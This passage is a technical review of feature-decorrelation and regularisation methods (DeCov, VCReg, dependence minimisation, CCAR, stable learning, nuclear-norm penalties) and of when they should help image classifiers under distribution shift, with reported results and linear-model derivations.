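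Cogswell and colleagues had an easier task in their CIFAR-10 experiments because they penalised a layer of only 64 units. Zhu and colleagues also penalised intermediate layers, whose outputs form a grid of vectors for each image. They treated each grid position as a separate example, which makes N much larger. But positions in the same image are not independent, which can produce outliers in the covariance matrix and unstable gradients. They therefore made the penalty grow linearly rather than quadratically for large covariances.

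### Uncorrelated features can still be redundant

Zero correlation rules out only a linear relationship. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a variable x spread evenly between −a and a. The correlation between x and x² is zero, although x determines x² completely. If x measured how much water a photograph contains, with 0 as the average, x² would measure how unusual that amount is. A covariance penalty would not penalize this pair of features, even though together they would give a classifier information only about the water.

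De Plaen and colleagues replace the covariance penalty with networks trained against each other. For each coordinate, one small network transforms its value and another predicts the transformed value from all the other coordinates. Training adjusts both small networks to reduce the prediction error and the main network to increase it. The transformed values have a variance of 1, so an average error of 1 means that the other coordinates don't help predict them. If two coordinates are x and x², a predictor given x can compute x² exactly, so the main network has to change the features to increase the error.

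De Plaen and colleagues proved that, if the small networks have unlimited capacity, the contest reaches its optimum exactly when all the coordinates are mutually independent. In their test on Tiny ImageNet, the error converged to 1, and much less dependence remained than with linear decorrelation. They too had to add a variance floor, because the standardisation inside the contest lets the raw features shrink towards zero.

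Even independent features can all describe a single property of an image. De Plaen and colleagues note that a network with spare coordinates could encode a number from 1 to 16 as four binary digits. If all sixteen numbers are equally common, the digits are independent, even though together they encode only one property. Decorrelation can remove copies of a spurious cue, but the network may not replace them with a more reliable cue.

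### Small gains on ordinary test data

The original DeCov experiments measured accuracy on ordinary test images. The first two rows of the table use a small convolutional network. Network in Network is a larger convolutional design from 2014.

| Network and dataset | Neither (%) | DeCov (%) | Dropout (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 75.24 | 79.72 | 77.45 | 79.75 |
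| Small network, CIFAR-100 | 38.52 | 40.34 | 43.55 | 45.10 |
| Network in Network, ImageNet | 58.67 | 58.85 | 58.95 | 59.08 |

On CIFAR-10, DeCov raised test accuracy from 75.2% to 79.7%, while the best weight decay from a grid search reached only 75.29%. The gap between training and test accuracy fell from 24.8 points to 9.1, mostly because training accuracy fell from 100% to 88.8%. On ImageNet, DeCov gained only 0.2 points. In AlexNet, another ImageNet network, dropout did better than DeCov at most image sizes. Adding DeCov to networks that Cogswell and colleagues had already trained with dropout brought no improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly.

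These are early networks, and 79.7% on CIFAR-10 is far below the 96.1% of the wide residual network in Dauphin and Cubuk's experiments. The results show that DeCov can reduce overfitting in a small network that overfits badly, but they are weak evidence about its effect on a modern network with data augmentation and normalisation. Zhu and colleagues later wrote that penalties of this kind, including their own, give only modest gains on the dataset used for training.

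Cogswell and colleagues also ran one experiment in which a correlation changed between training and testing. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to name both. In training, a left digit between 0 and 4 always came with a right digit between 5 and 9, but at test time the two digits were unrelated. A network that had learned to use one digit as a clue to the other would therefore make mistakes.

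| Method | Left digit (%) | Right digit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No DeCov or dropout | 97.94 | 96.75 |
| Best weight decay from a grid search | 97.86 | 96.21 |
| Dropout | 98.45 | 97.39 |
| DeCov | 98.74 | 97.99 |

DeCov did best on both digits, and weight decay did not help. The bias was stronger for the right digit, where DeCov beat dropout by 0.60 points, against 0.29 on the left. Cogswell and colleagues conclude that DeCov corrects best for the false correlation. But the plain network also made more errors on the right digit. DeCov removed 38% of those errors and 39% of the errors on the left. Compared with dropout, it removed 23% on the right and 19% on the left. DeCov may therefore have reduced overfitting equally on both digits. Results on a test set that kept the training correlation would have helped to settle this, but Cogswell and colleagues did not report any.

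### Larger gains on new classes

Zhu and colleagues measured new-class transfer from ImageNet to eight other datasets with three networks, including the recent convolutional network ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They trained the VCReg versions with the standard recipes of PyTorch, a software library, and downloaded pretrained ordinary versions from the same library.

| Network | Ordinary training (%) | VCReg (%) | Gain (points) |
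|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.33 | 67.96 | 5.63 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.44 | 73.40 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/32 | 64.20 | 65.19 | 0.99 |

The gains for ResNet-50 varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 15.7 points on aircraft models, 10.9 on flowers and 10.5 on cars, but by only 0.2 on pets and 0.6 on scenes. The first three datasets account for 82% of the total gain. They all require fine distinctions within a broad category, and training on ImageNet labels does little to preserve the details needed for those distinctions.

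On ResNet-50, Zhu and colleagues also tested DeCov, which averaged 62.83%, and WLD-Reg, a related 2023 penalty that rewards diversity among features within a layer, which averaged 63.63%. Both did only slightly better than ordinary training. The variance floor may not explain VCReg's lead over DeCov, because VCReg also acts on the intermediate layers and was the only one of the three penalties whose strength Zhu and colleagues tuned for this task.

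VCReg's effect depends heavily on which layers it is applied to. In a very small ConvNeXt, Zhu and colleagues compared applying it to the final feature vector alone with applying it to the output of every block. Average accuracy over six datasets was 66.4% with the final vector alone and 69.9% with every block, and the difference on cars was 8.5 points. The comparison lists no unpenalised network, so it doesn't show whether penalising the final feature vector helps at all. VCReg's headline results come from penalising the whole network, so they are only weak evidence about penalising h.

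A further experiment suggests that VCReg helps a new linear layer by preserving differences within the training classes. Zhu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt to sort CIFAR-100 into 20 broad groups, froze the features, and fitted a new layer to the 100 original classes. VCReg raised accuracy from 60.7% to 72.9%. Separating the original classes requires differences within each group, which neural collapse onto the 20 groups would discard. In an ImageNet-trained ConvNeXt, VCReg doubled the ratio of the spread within classes to the distance between them, from 0.28 to 0.56. This fits the calculation for ResNet-50, where the two targets force the features to vary within each class.

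De Plaen and colleagues found a stronger version of the same effect in Clevr-4, a collection of 100,000 computer-generated images of objects. The shape, texture, colour and number of the objects vary independently, and each has ten possible values. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise only the shape, then measured how well the frozen features predicted each property by giving every image the majority label of its nearest neighbours in feature space.

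| Training | Shape (%) | Texture (%) | Colour (%) | Number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100.0 | 25.0 | 16.4 | 36.1 |
| With dependence minimisation | 99.9 | 81.8 | 98.9 | 36.0 |

The penalised network's features encoded colour almost perfectly, although the training labels contained no information about it. The number of objects was as independent of shape as colour was, but the accuracy of predicting it did not improve. Removing dependence therefore led the network to learn some properties missing from the labels, but not all of them. De Plaen and colleagues compared the method only with plain cross-entropy, so a covariance penalty with a variance floor might have worked as well.

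They present the method as a way to handle unfamiliar combinations. In their example, a classifier is trained on red squares, green triangles and blue triangles, and is then shown a red triangle. If it has learned only colour, it classifies the red triangle as a square. The Clevr-4 experiment does not test this, because the original head never classifies anything unfamiliar. Shape alone can't distinguish the green triangles from the blue ones, and even if the features include both colour and shape, the head might still give colour more weight when classifying the red triangle.

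Their self-supervised results on ImageNet are also evidence that less dependence isn't always better. Dependence minimisation reduced the average dependence between coordinates to 0.022, where 0 means none, compared with 0.130 for VICReg. But a linear classifier on the frozen features reached only 65.3% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for VICReg. DINO, the most accurate method in their comparison, reached 75.3% with by far the highest dependence, 0.490. De Plaen and colleagues suggest that the features learned by dependence minimisation hold the information in a form that a linear layer can't easily extract. This would also be a problem for an ordinary classifier, because its head is linear.

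### Noise, corruption and new hospitals

Zhu and colleagues report that VCReg makes networks more robust to noise. They added random noise to HMDB51, a dataset of short human-action clips, and fine-tuned existing pretrained video networks on it. The networks with VCReg scored higher at all three noise levels. Because the fine-tuning clips were noisy too, this shows that VCReg helps a network learn from noisy data, but it doesn't test whether VCReg helps a network trained on clean clips handle noisy ones. Even without added noise, VCReg raised scores by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Zhu and colleagues also repeated the gradient starvation study's test with two interlocking shapes, and VCReg produced a curved boundary with wider margins than the logit penalty did. That test is a two-dimensional toy problem with no distribution shift.

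Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, tested noise that the network had not seen in training. Their penalty gives each class its own block of feature coordinates and penalises activity outside it:

L_CCAR = mean of h_j² over all coordinates j outside the block of class y

With 512 feature coordinates and 100 classes, CCAR assigns each class a block of five coordinates and penalises the remaining 12 for every class. For any one image, it is therefore close to a norm penalty on 507 of the 512 coordinates. Coordinates in different blocks end up nearly uncorrelated because they respond to different classes, but the five coordinates within a block can be exact copies of one another without increasing the penalty.

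Samanta and colleagues mainly studied training with wrong labels. They replaced between 0% and 90% of the training labels at random, then measured accuracy by training a new linear layer on the frozen features. With correct labels, CCAR scored 75.7% on CIFAR-100, against 74.5% for cross-entropy and 75.7% for a contrastive loss, which pulls altered copies of the same image together. With 90% of the labels replaced, CCAR scored 74.2%, cross-entropy 52.7% and the contrastive loss 72.3%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet at the same noise level, CCAR scored 80.0% and the contrastive loss 79.5%, a difference within the reported uncertainty. CCAR is clearly better than plain cross-entropy when many labels are wrong, but so are other auxiliary losses.

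Samanta and colleagues compared CCAR only with cross-entropy in the corruption tests. CCAR was consistently more accurate under random noise or a single-step adversarial attack, but no better under a 20-step attack. They ran these tests on networks trained with 40% wrong labels. At that level, CCAR was already 4.3 points ahead of cross-entropy on clean images from the same ImageNet subset, so its lead on noisy images could reflect better learning from bad labels rather than better tolerance of noise. These results don't show whether CCAR would improve accuracy on corrupted images for a network trained with correct labels.

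The theory behind CCAR does not settle the question either. Samanta and colleagues proved that, if each class stays inside its block, a disturbance to the feature vector h must exceed a certain size to change the prediction. But a small change in the pixels can produce a large change in h, and the penalty does not directly prevent this, which is consistent with the failure under the 20-step attack.

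In *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined VICReg's terms with style mixing, which swaps the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel between images to imitate a change of lighting or microscope stain. VICReg's terms then keep the features of the original and altered versions similar while preserving their variance and reducing their covariance. Pei and colleagues tested the method on real shifts using Camelyon17, where a network must detect tumours in tissue from an unseen hospital, and iWildCam, where it must identify animals at unseen camera locations.

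They started the same four robust training methods from features learned by their method, by ERM and by a competing method, Bonsai. The table gives the range across the four methods.

| Starting features | Camelyon17 (%) | iWildCam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.6–76.1 | 28.5–28.8 |
| Bonsai | 64.8–76.4 | 25.8–27.6 |
| Pei and colleagues' method | 84.3–86.6 | 31.1–33.1 |

The covariance term may have contributed little to the large gain of about ten points at a new hospital. Pei and colleagues did not report results without that term, and the method also switches off some feature channels, penalises information about which hospital an image came from, and matches the channel statistics of original and altered images. Style mixing is a more likely cause on Camelyon17, since colour correction alone brought a large gain in the prostate cancer study by Pohjonen and colleagues.

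### The choice of decorrelation loss can reverse the result

Nguyen-Lam and colleagues compared several decorrelation losses in the same system, which few studies do. Their network uses DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and keeps its weights fixed. It divides each image into seven object-like parts and describes each part with 768 numbers. Training changes only a small network that weights the parts and a 768 × 768 matrix that projects them. At test time, the system is given ten labelled images from each of ten new classes, whose objects are absent from the training classes, and has to classify further images. The table shows accuracy on CGQA, a dataset of images made by artificially combining pictures of objects.

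| Penalty on the projected parts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 88.15 |
| Squared correlations | 93.46 |
| Full whitening: no covariances, every variance equal to 1 | 88.68 |
| VICReg | 87.33 |

The correlation penalty gained 5.3 points, while whitening gained 0.5 points in a single run and VICReg lost 0.8. Nguyen-Lam and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the constraints that whitening and VICReg place on variance. Cross-entropy pulls the examples of each class together, which can reduce a coordinate's standard deviation below VICReg's floor. The variance term then pushes every example away from the overall mean, partly undoing the clustering. Whitening is stricter because it requires every variance to equal 1. Vectors scaled to length 1 can't meet this requirement, because their 768 variances add up to at most 1, not 768.

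Nguyen-Lam and colleagues partly acknowledge a gap in this explanation. Their classifier compares vectors only by angle, so scaling up the projection matrix would raise every standard deviation above the floor without changing any prediction. A solution that satisfies both losses therefore exists, and the conflict with VICReg arises from the path that training takes.

Their theory also does not explain why the correlation penalty helps. They prove that rotating the projected vectors can always remove the correlations from a solution without increasing cross-entropy. But a rotation leaves every angle, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. The proof shows that the penalty need not do harm, but the 5.3-point gain must come from some other change that the penalty makes to the projection during training.

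The poor result for VICReg also seems to contradict the results for VCReg, which uses the same floor. This may be because Zhu and colleagues trained the whole network, so the floor could lead it to learn new features from the images. A projection matrix on fixed DINOv2 features can only reweight and recombine existing information. The size of the benefit also depends on the data. On COBJ, a second dataset of natural photographs, the correlation penalty raised accuracy on unseen objects by only 1.0 point, from 87.32% to 88.32%, and slightly lowered the combined score across all the dataset's tests, from 77.51% to 77.31%.

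## When should removing correlation help under shift, in theory?

Experimental results on whether decorrelation helps under shift are inconsistent, but linear models are simple enough that we can work out when it should help. In a linear model, decorrelating the features can make predictions more robust only by changing which features the network learns or which directions an L2 penalty on the head shrinks.

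### The error of a linear fit under shift

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, give the exact error of least-squares regression when the test inputs have a different covariance from the training inputs. Suppose a linear model predicts a number y from H features, and y is a fixed linear function of the features plus noise of variance σ². The features are Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariance is C_train in training and C_test at test time. With N training examples, the expected squared error of the prediction, leaving out noise in the test labels, is

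error = σ² / (N − H − 1) × tr(C_test C_train⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of the ratios of test variance to training variance along the principal directions of the training features. A shift therefore does the most harm when it adds variance in a direction in which the features hardly varied in training, because the training data provide little information about the right weight there.

For example, a bird's shape and its background could be two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 in training. If their correlation in the test data is r, the trace is (2 − 1.8r)/0.19. This is 2 if the correlation stays at 0.9, about 10.5 if the features become uncorrelated, and about 19 if the correlation reverses to −0.9. Nearly all of the increase comes from the difference between the two features, which varied little in training.

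If the features had been uncorrelated in training, the trace would be 2 whatever their correlation at test time. Collecting photographs in which birds and backgrounds vary independently would therefore help.

Tripuraneni and colleagues found a similar pattern in random-feature regression, where a hidden layer keeps its random weights and training fits only the output layer. If a shift leaves the total variance unchanged and label noise is low, moving variance towards directions that had little variance in training raises the error.

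The formula covers only errors caused by label noise, which shrink as N grows. It assumes that the true rule is linear and stays the same, so least squares gives the background the correct weight on average. It doesn't describe a network that would still rely on the background however much training data it had.

### Whitening the features changes nothing for an unpenalised head

Whitening is a linear map that makes the training features uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Suppose we apply any invertible matrix A to the features, in training and at test time. Both covariances change, but the trace does not:

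tr(A C_test Aᵀ (A C_train Aᵀ)⁻¹) = tr(A C_test C_train⁻¹ A⁻¹) = tr(C_test C_train⁻¹)

In the bird example, we could replace the background feature with the background minus 0.9 times the shape. In training, this new feature is uncorrelated with shape and has a variance of 0.19, although shape and background are still correlated in the photographs. If backgrounds become independent of birds at test time, the new feature's variance rises to 1.81 and its correlation with shape becomes −0.67. The trace is 1 + 1.81/0.19, which is again about 10.5.

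The same holds for a classifier. A head W on the original features produces the same logits as the head WA⁻¹ on the features transformed by A, so the best unpenalised head makes the same predictions with either set. But gradient descent's path depends on how the features are scaled, so whitening can still matter if training stops early or if the classes are separable and no finite head minimises the loss. Whitening also matters for a classifier that compares only angles, such as the one in which Nguyen-Lam and colleagues found a gain of 5.3 points from a correlation penalty.

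DeCov and VCReg are applied during training, so they can also change the features that earlier layers learn. The invariance argument does not rule out a benefit from this change.

### What changes with an L2 penalty on the head

An L2 penalty of strength λ multiplies the weight along a direction with variance v by v/(v + λ), so it shrinks directions with little variance the most. Suppose the label is the bird's shape plus noise, so the correct weights are 1 on shape and 0 on background. The table shows the result of minimising the mean squared error plus λ‖w‖² with λ = 0.1. Its last two columns give the error when the correlation reverses to −0.9 and the number of examples N is large.

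| Head | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Error from wrong weights | Error from label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, original or whitened features | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19.1 σ²/N |
| L2 penalty, original features | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.238 | 4.8 σ²/N |
| L2 penalty, whitened features | 0.909 | 0 | 0.008 | 15.7 σ²/N |

On the original features, the penalty keeps 95% of the weight on the sum of the two features but only 50% of the weight on their difference. This uneven shrinkage leaves the head with some weight on the background. After whitening, the penalty shrinks every direction equally, so the background weight stays at zero.

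Whitening therefore removes a reliance on the background that the L2 penalty created, but it lets in more noise. With σ² = 1, its total error is lower when there are more than about 48 examples. If the label depended equally on both features, whitening would do worse at any sample size, because the penalty on the original features would shrink the correct weights less and let in less noise.

Tuning the penalty has almost the same effect as whitening here. With λ = 0.01 on the original features, the background weight falls to 0.04, and both kinds of error almost match those in the bottom row. A decorrelation method that beats weight decay at one fixed strength may therefore do so only because the decay was too strong.

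An L2 penalty on the head after whitening equals a penalty on the head's mean squared output on the original features, so in this model the logit penalty has the same effect as whitening plus weight decay. This fits the earlier bird example, where the logit penalty reduced the classifier's response to the background to zero.

### Reweighting the examples

Stable learning removes dependence by weighting the training examples differently in the loss. Suppose 1,000 bird photographs are split equally between waterbirds and landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 950 of them but not in the other 50. A weight of 0.53 on each matching photograph and 10 on each mismatched one makes bird and background independent in the weighted data. Whitening can't make them independent, because it leaves the mix of photographs unchanged.

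Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, proved what such weights can achieve. They define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set S of input variables that predicts the label as well as all the inputs X do:

E[Y | S] = E[Y | X]

If the label depends only on the bird's shape, then S contains only the shape. If we weight the data to make all the inputs independent, the background is independent of the shape, so it is uncorrelated with the label. A linear model fitted to the weighted data then gives the background a coefficient of exactly zero, even if the label depends on shape in a nonlinear way that the model can't fit. The guarantee is weaker for a variable inside S. Some choice of weights gives it a nonzero coefficient, but in rare cases the method can miss it.

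The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- The distribution of the inputs may change, but the relation between inputs and label may not.
- The test inputs take only values that were possible in training.
- Every combination of input values has a positive probability in training. If the background always matched the bird, no weights could make up for the missing photographs.
- The weights are exact and the data unlimited. With finite data, the error bound has one term that shrinks as 1/N and another that depends on the error in the weights, which more data removes only if it also improves the weights.

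Removing only linear correlation is not always enough, because the background could still depend on the square of the shape. If the label depends on that square, a linear model will use the background to predict the label. Xu and colleagues simulated ten inputs, five of which determined the label. When a small neural network generated the labels and the spurious correlation was strong, reweighting to remove linear correlation failed to identify those five, while reweighting for full independence did much better.

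Even under these assumptions, reweighting helps only if the model is too simple or the data are limited. The full set of inputs also predicts the label optimally, so selecting among them doesn't help a flexible enough model with unlimited data. If a linear model is correct, reweighting can't improve on ordinary least squares on average. In the bird example with large samples, both methods have the same error from label noise at every test correlation.

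Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. With weights of 0.53 and 10, 1,000 photographs provide about as much information as 190 equally weighted ones. For two Gaussian features, the exact weights have infinite variance once the correlation reaches 0.5, because a few rare examples receive very large weights.

*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that trying to remove harmless correlations can increase error. In one simulation, the inputs that determined the label had correlations of 0.9 with one another, and linear reweighting tried to remove these too. With 1,000 examples, its average error across the test settings was 0.600, compared with 0.393 for ordinary least squares. With 15,000 examples, the errors were 0.391 and 0.382.

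Yu and colleagues' remedy is to learn ten sets of weights from different random starting points and average them. Many sets of weights can remove the correlations, and they proved that, for a strict version of linear reweighting, the average of valid sets is also valid. Averaging reduced the error of linear reweighting to 0.507 with 1,000 examples and 0.375 with 15,000, beating least squares only with the larger sample.

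### Stable learning in a deep network

*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to the features of a deep network. Its method, StableNet, alternates between training the network on the weighted loss and adjusting the sample weights to reduce the dependence between every pair of features.

To detect nonlinear dependence, StableNet passes each feature through several random cosine functions, √2 cos(ωx + φ), and penalises the weighted covariances between the transformed features. It also keeps running averages of features and sample weights from earlier batches, since a single batch gives a noisy estimate of dependence. It uses the sample weights only during training.

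StableNet reweights the training images, which affects the features only indirectly, whereas DeCov trains the network directly to decorrelate them.

Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet, their reweighting method, on a convolutional network that classified handwritten digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds. With random backgrounds, StableNet raised accuracy only from 96.9% to 97.4%. When 95% of the training images in each class shared one kind of background that was misleading at test time, it raised accuracy from 66.1% to 75.5%. These results fit the theory that reweighting should help most when a spurious correlation is strong.

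StableNet raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy on PACS from 79.9% to 84.7%. This is weaker evidence, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned plain ERM could match specialised methods on such datasets. On real photographs, removing nonlinear dependence as well as linear correlation improved accuracy further.

The theorem does not fully explain these gains. It treats the input variables as given, but a network's features change during training. A single feature can respond to both the bird and the water, and no set of weights can separate the two within that feature. The relation between features and label can also change under shift, even if the relation between images and label does not.

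### A penalty must cover the directions that move

Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, asks which directions a penalty must act on to protect against a given shift. Suppose the shift adds a random change Δ to the input without changing the label. The matrix Σ_task = E[ΔΔᵀ] describes the directions of this change. The training penalty is

λ E[tr(JᵀJ Σ′)]

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input, and Σ′ sets which input directions the penalty acts on.

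The theorem concerns a simplified linear model. Let v be the weights that the task alone would produce. The model minimises ½‖w − v‖² + λwᵀΣ′w, which gives

w = (I + 2λΣ′)⁻¹ v

The drift wᵀΣ_task w measures how far the shift moves the output. As λ grows, the penalty shrinks w to zero in every direction that Σ′ covers and leaves it unchanged in the others. The drift therefore goes to zero for every possible v in the directions of the shift only if Σ′ covers all of those directions.

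For example, suppose the task gives a weight of 0.6 to shape and 0.8 to the colour of the light, and only the colour changes at deployment. The three penalties in the table have the same total strength.

| Directions penalised | Weight on shape, λ = 2 | Drift, λ = 2 | Drift as λ grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.60 | 0.026 | 0 |
| Both equally | 0.20 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Shape only | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

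Without a penalty, the drift is 0.64. Penalising both directions equally reduces the drift even when we don't know what will change, but it also reduces the useful weight on shape. Lower drift therefore doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, and a very strong penalty would leave the model with no signal.

In a linear encoder, the equal penalty is ordinary weight decay. Weight decay therefore covers every direction, so a penalty aimed at the right directions can improve only the trade-off between drift and signal. Rajput also proved that, as λ grows, the drift under any two penalties that cover the shift differs by at most a constant factor. For deep networks in general, the equal penalty is not equivalent to weight decay, and the coverage theorem has not been proved.

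Rajput tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST by adding strong noise in 16 known directions at test time. Removing those directions outright from a small network raised accuracy from 39.9% to 75.8%, while removing the wrong directions gave 44.1%. An ordinary training penalty gave 64.6% when applied to the right directions, 61.8% when applied to the wrong ones and 61.6% when applied to all directions equally, compared with 44.0% without a penalty. At practical penalty strengths, having some penalty mattered much more than choosing the right directions.

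Rajput's penalty limits sensitivity to the input rather than the norm or covariance of the features, but part of the argument also applies to feature-norm penalties. For a linear encoder h = Wx, the mean squared feature norm is tr(W M Wᵀ), where M is the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs. Embedding L2 is then Rajput's penalty with Σ′ = M, so it penalizes sensitivity only along directions present in the training inputs. If every training scan has the same stain colour, embedding L2 may do little to reduce the network's sensitivity to other colours, whereas weight decay still penalizes it.

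A covariance penalty gives even less protection. If only one feature coordinate responds to colour and the others are uncorrelated with that coordinate, the penalty is zero however strong the response is.

### When shrinking a direction helps

Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*, show that when training multiplies the features along one direction by ε < 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, a head with an L2 penalty behaves as if the penalty along that direction had risen from λ to λ/ε². Halving the features along that direction, for example, quadruples the penalty. Without an L2 penalty, the head can undo the change by multiplying its weight along that direction by 1/ε.

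Yao and colleagues analyze an example with two Gaussian features and a label that is a hidden quantity with variance 1. One feature, the shape, equals the label plus noise. The other, the background, has correlation r with the label in training and none at test time. They prove that, with any positive L2 penalty, shrinking the background direction further always lowers the test error.

The table uses their formulas with r = 0.9, λ = 0.1, and a variance of 1 for both the background and the noise in the shape. Always predicting the average label would give an error of 1.

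| Scale of background, ε | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Error if the correlation stays at 0.9 | Error if it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Shrinking the background to a tenth of its size more than halves the error under shift but nearly triples the error on ordinary data. Anyone who tuned ε on ordinary validation data would therefore choose not to shrink the background.

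Removing correlation does not help in this example. The shape is noisy, so the background improves predictions on the training data. An unpenalised head gives the background a weight of 0.76, and neither whitening nor reweighting the examples according to their features changes how much the head relies on it. The guarantee for stable learning doesn't apply, because the relation between the two features and the label changes at test time.

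Shrinking the background direction helps only if that direction is also separate from the useful one. When the two coincide, shrinking removes the signal. In Yao and colleagues' example, reducing the shared direction to a tenth of its size raises the error from 0.67 to 0.86. Someone must therefore identify a direction that is both unstable and separate from the signal. Neither weight decay nor a covariance penalty does this. VCReg's variance term could even counteract the shrinking, since it penalises coordinates that vary too little.

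Yao and colleagues look for the unstable direction with a second network, trained to predict which environment each training example came from. They train the encoder to make this prediction difficult while preserving enough information to reconstruct its input. On a benchmark of artificial graphs, this raised accuracy under shift from 65.9% to 69.6%, averaged over three runs.

The gain was largest, at 3.8 points, with the strongest L2 penalty on the head and vanished at a moderate strength, which is consistent with the theory. But it returned at the weakest penalties, reaching 2.4 points, even though the head should have been able to undo most of the shrinking there. This suggests that the encoder had also learned different features, an effect the linear theory does not include.

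## Should features use more dimensions or fewer?

VCReg makes features vary across all their dimensions, and it improved transfer to new classes. A nuclear-norm penalty on the features instead concentrates them in a few directions, and it improved accuracy on unseen domains. Both results appear in the literature as OOD gains, so they seem to conflict.

Part of the disagreement is about which dimensions to count, because features can vary between classes or within a class. Complete neural collapse removes all the variation within classes and keeps only the K − 1 directions between K classes, which are enough to separate the training classes perfectly.

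Ordinary training already compresses features a great deal. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tracks their effective rank, a measure of how many directions they use substantially, after scaling by the size of the network's weights. It fell sharply early in training, by a factor of up to 300 in the largest fully connected network, and it fell faster and further in bigger networks. A nuclear-norm penalty increases this compression, and VCReg works against it.

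### A penalty that compresses the features

The main case for compression comes from Shi, Ming and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization*. Their method, ERM-NU, minimises

cross-entropy + λ‖Φ‖\*

where each row of Φ is the feature vector of one image in the batch. They would like to penalise the rank of Φ, but rank changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so they use the nuclear norm instead. In linear models weight decay already penalises the nuclear norm of the logits, whereas ERM-NU penalises that of the features. The hope is that cross-entropy preserves the features that predict the label best and the penalty removes the rest.

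Shi and colleagues first tried this on points with two coordinates. The sign of x₁ always gives the class. The sign of x₂ agrees with the class for 70% of training points but only 30% of test points. A linear network reached 76% test accuracy with ERM and 94% with ERM-NU.

The geometry of the task implies that neither network is as close to perfect on ordinary data as the paper says. A straight boundary through the origin makes mistakes only where x₂ contradicts the class, so errors are 7/3 times as common under shift as on ordinary data. ERM's 24% error under shift therefore implies about 10% on ordinary data, and ERM-NU's 6% implies about 3%. Using x₁ alone would give no errors on ordinary or shifted data. ERM had not found the best boundary for its own training distribution, and the penalty seems to have helped on that distribution too.

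On DomainBed, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. They also added the penalty to SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps.

| Dataset | Classes | ERM (%) | ERM-NU (%) | Gain over ERM (points) | Gain when added to SWAD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| VLCS | 5 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| OfficeHome | 65 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
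| DomainNet | 345 | 40.9 | 43.4 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 10 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Average | | 63.3 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Some of these gains are less certain than others. On TerraIncognita the standard errors are 1.8 points for ERM and 0.6 for ERM-NU, so the 3.5-point gain is a little under two standard errors of the difference. The DomainNet gain is far larger than the reported noise. The PACS average combines a 2.7-point rise on art paintings with falls of 1.2 points on cartoons, 0.9 on photographs and 0.3 on sketches. Shi and colleagues took the ERM figures from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead of running ERM again, so differences between the two sets of runs could account for some of the gain.

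As Shi and colleagues increased compression by raising λ, accuracy on unseen domains first rose and then fell. They suggest that the penalty removes spurious features first and useful ones later. Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, also argue for an intermediate amount of redundancy, but they tested networks that reconstruct masked images, not classifiers.

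### What the theorem assumes

Shi and colleagues also proved that, in a simple model, weight decay can do worse than chance under shift while a limit on rank gives perfect accuracy. The network's features and head are fixed, and training sets only a weight for each feature. The r invariant features always point to the correct class. Each spurious feature points to the correct class with probability ½ + γ in training and ½ − γ at test. The strength of every feature is distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

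If there are 100 invariant features and γ = 0.4, so that each spurious feature is right 90% of the time in training and 10% at test, the theorem requires more than 625 spurious features. An L2 penalty is smaller when weight is spread over many features, so the network uses all of them. It gives each invariant feature a weight α and each spurious feature a smaller weight β, with α less than 1.9β. At test, the invariant features add 50α to the margin on average, which is less than 94β, and the spurious ones subtract at least 250β, so nearly every prediction is wrong. The theorem puts test accuracy at no more than e^(−r/10), which is 0.005% for r = 100.

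Now suppose the network can use at most 100 features. Each invariant feature predicts the label better than any spurious feature does, so the network keeps only invariant features and classifies every test example correctly.

This conclusion assumes that spurious features predict the training label less well than invariant ones. If spurious features predicted it better, the same limit would keep them. In the Colored MNIST test from the work on gradient starvation, colour predicts the training labels better than the digit's shape does.

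The comparison with weight decay also assumes that the decay is not too weak. With unlimited data and ever weaker decay, the L2 solution would also come to rely on the invariant features, because they can drive the training loss to zero, whereas any fixed share of weight on the spurious features causes some training errors. The theorem therefore shows that weight decay can fail badly at the wrong strength, but it does not show that tuned decay must fail.

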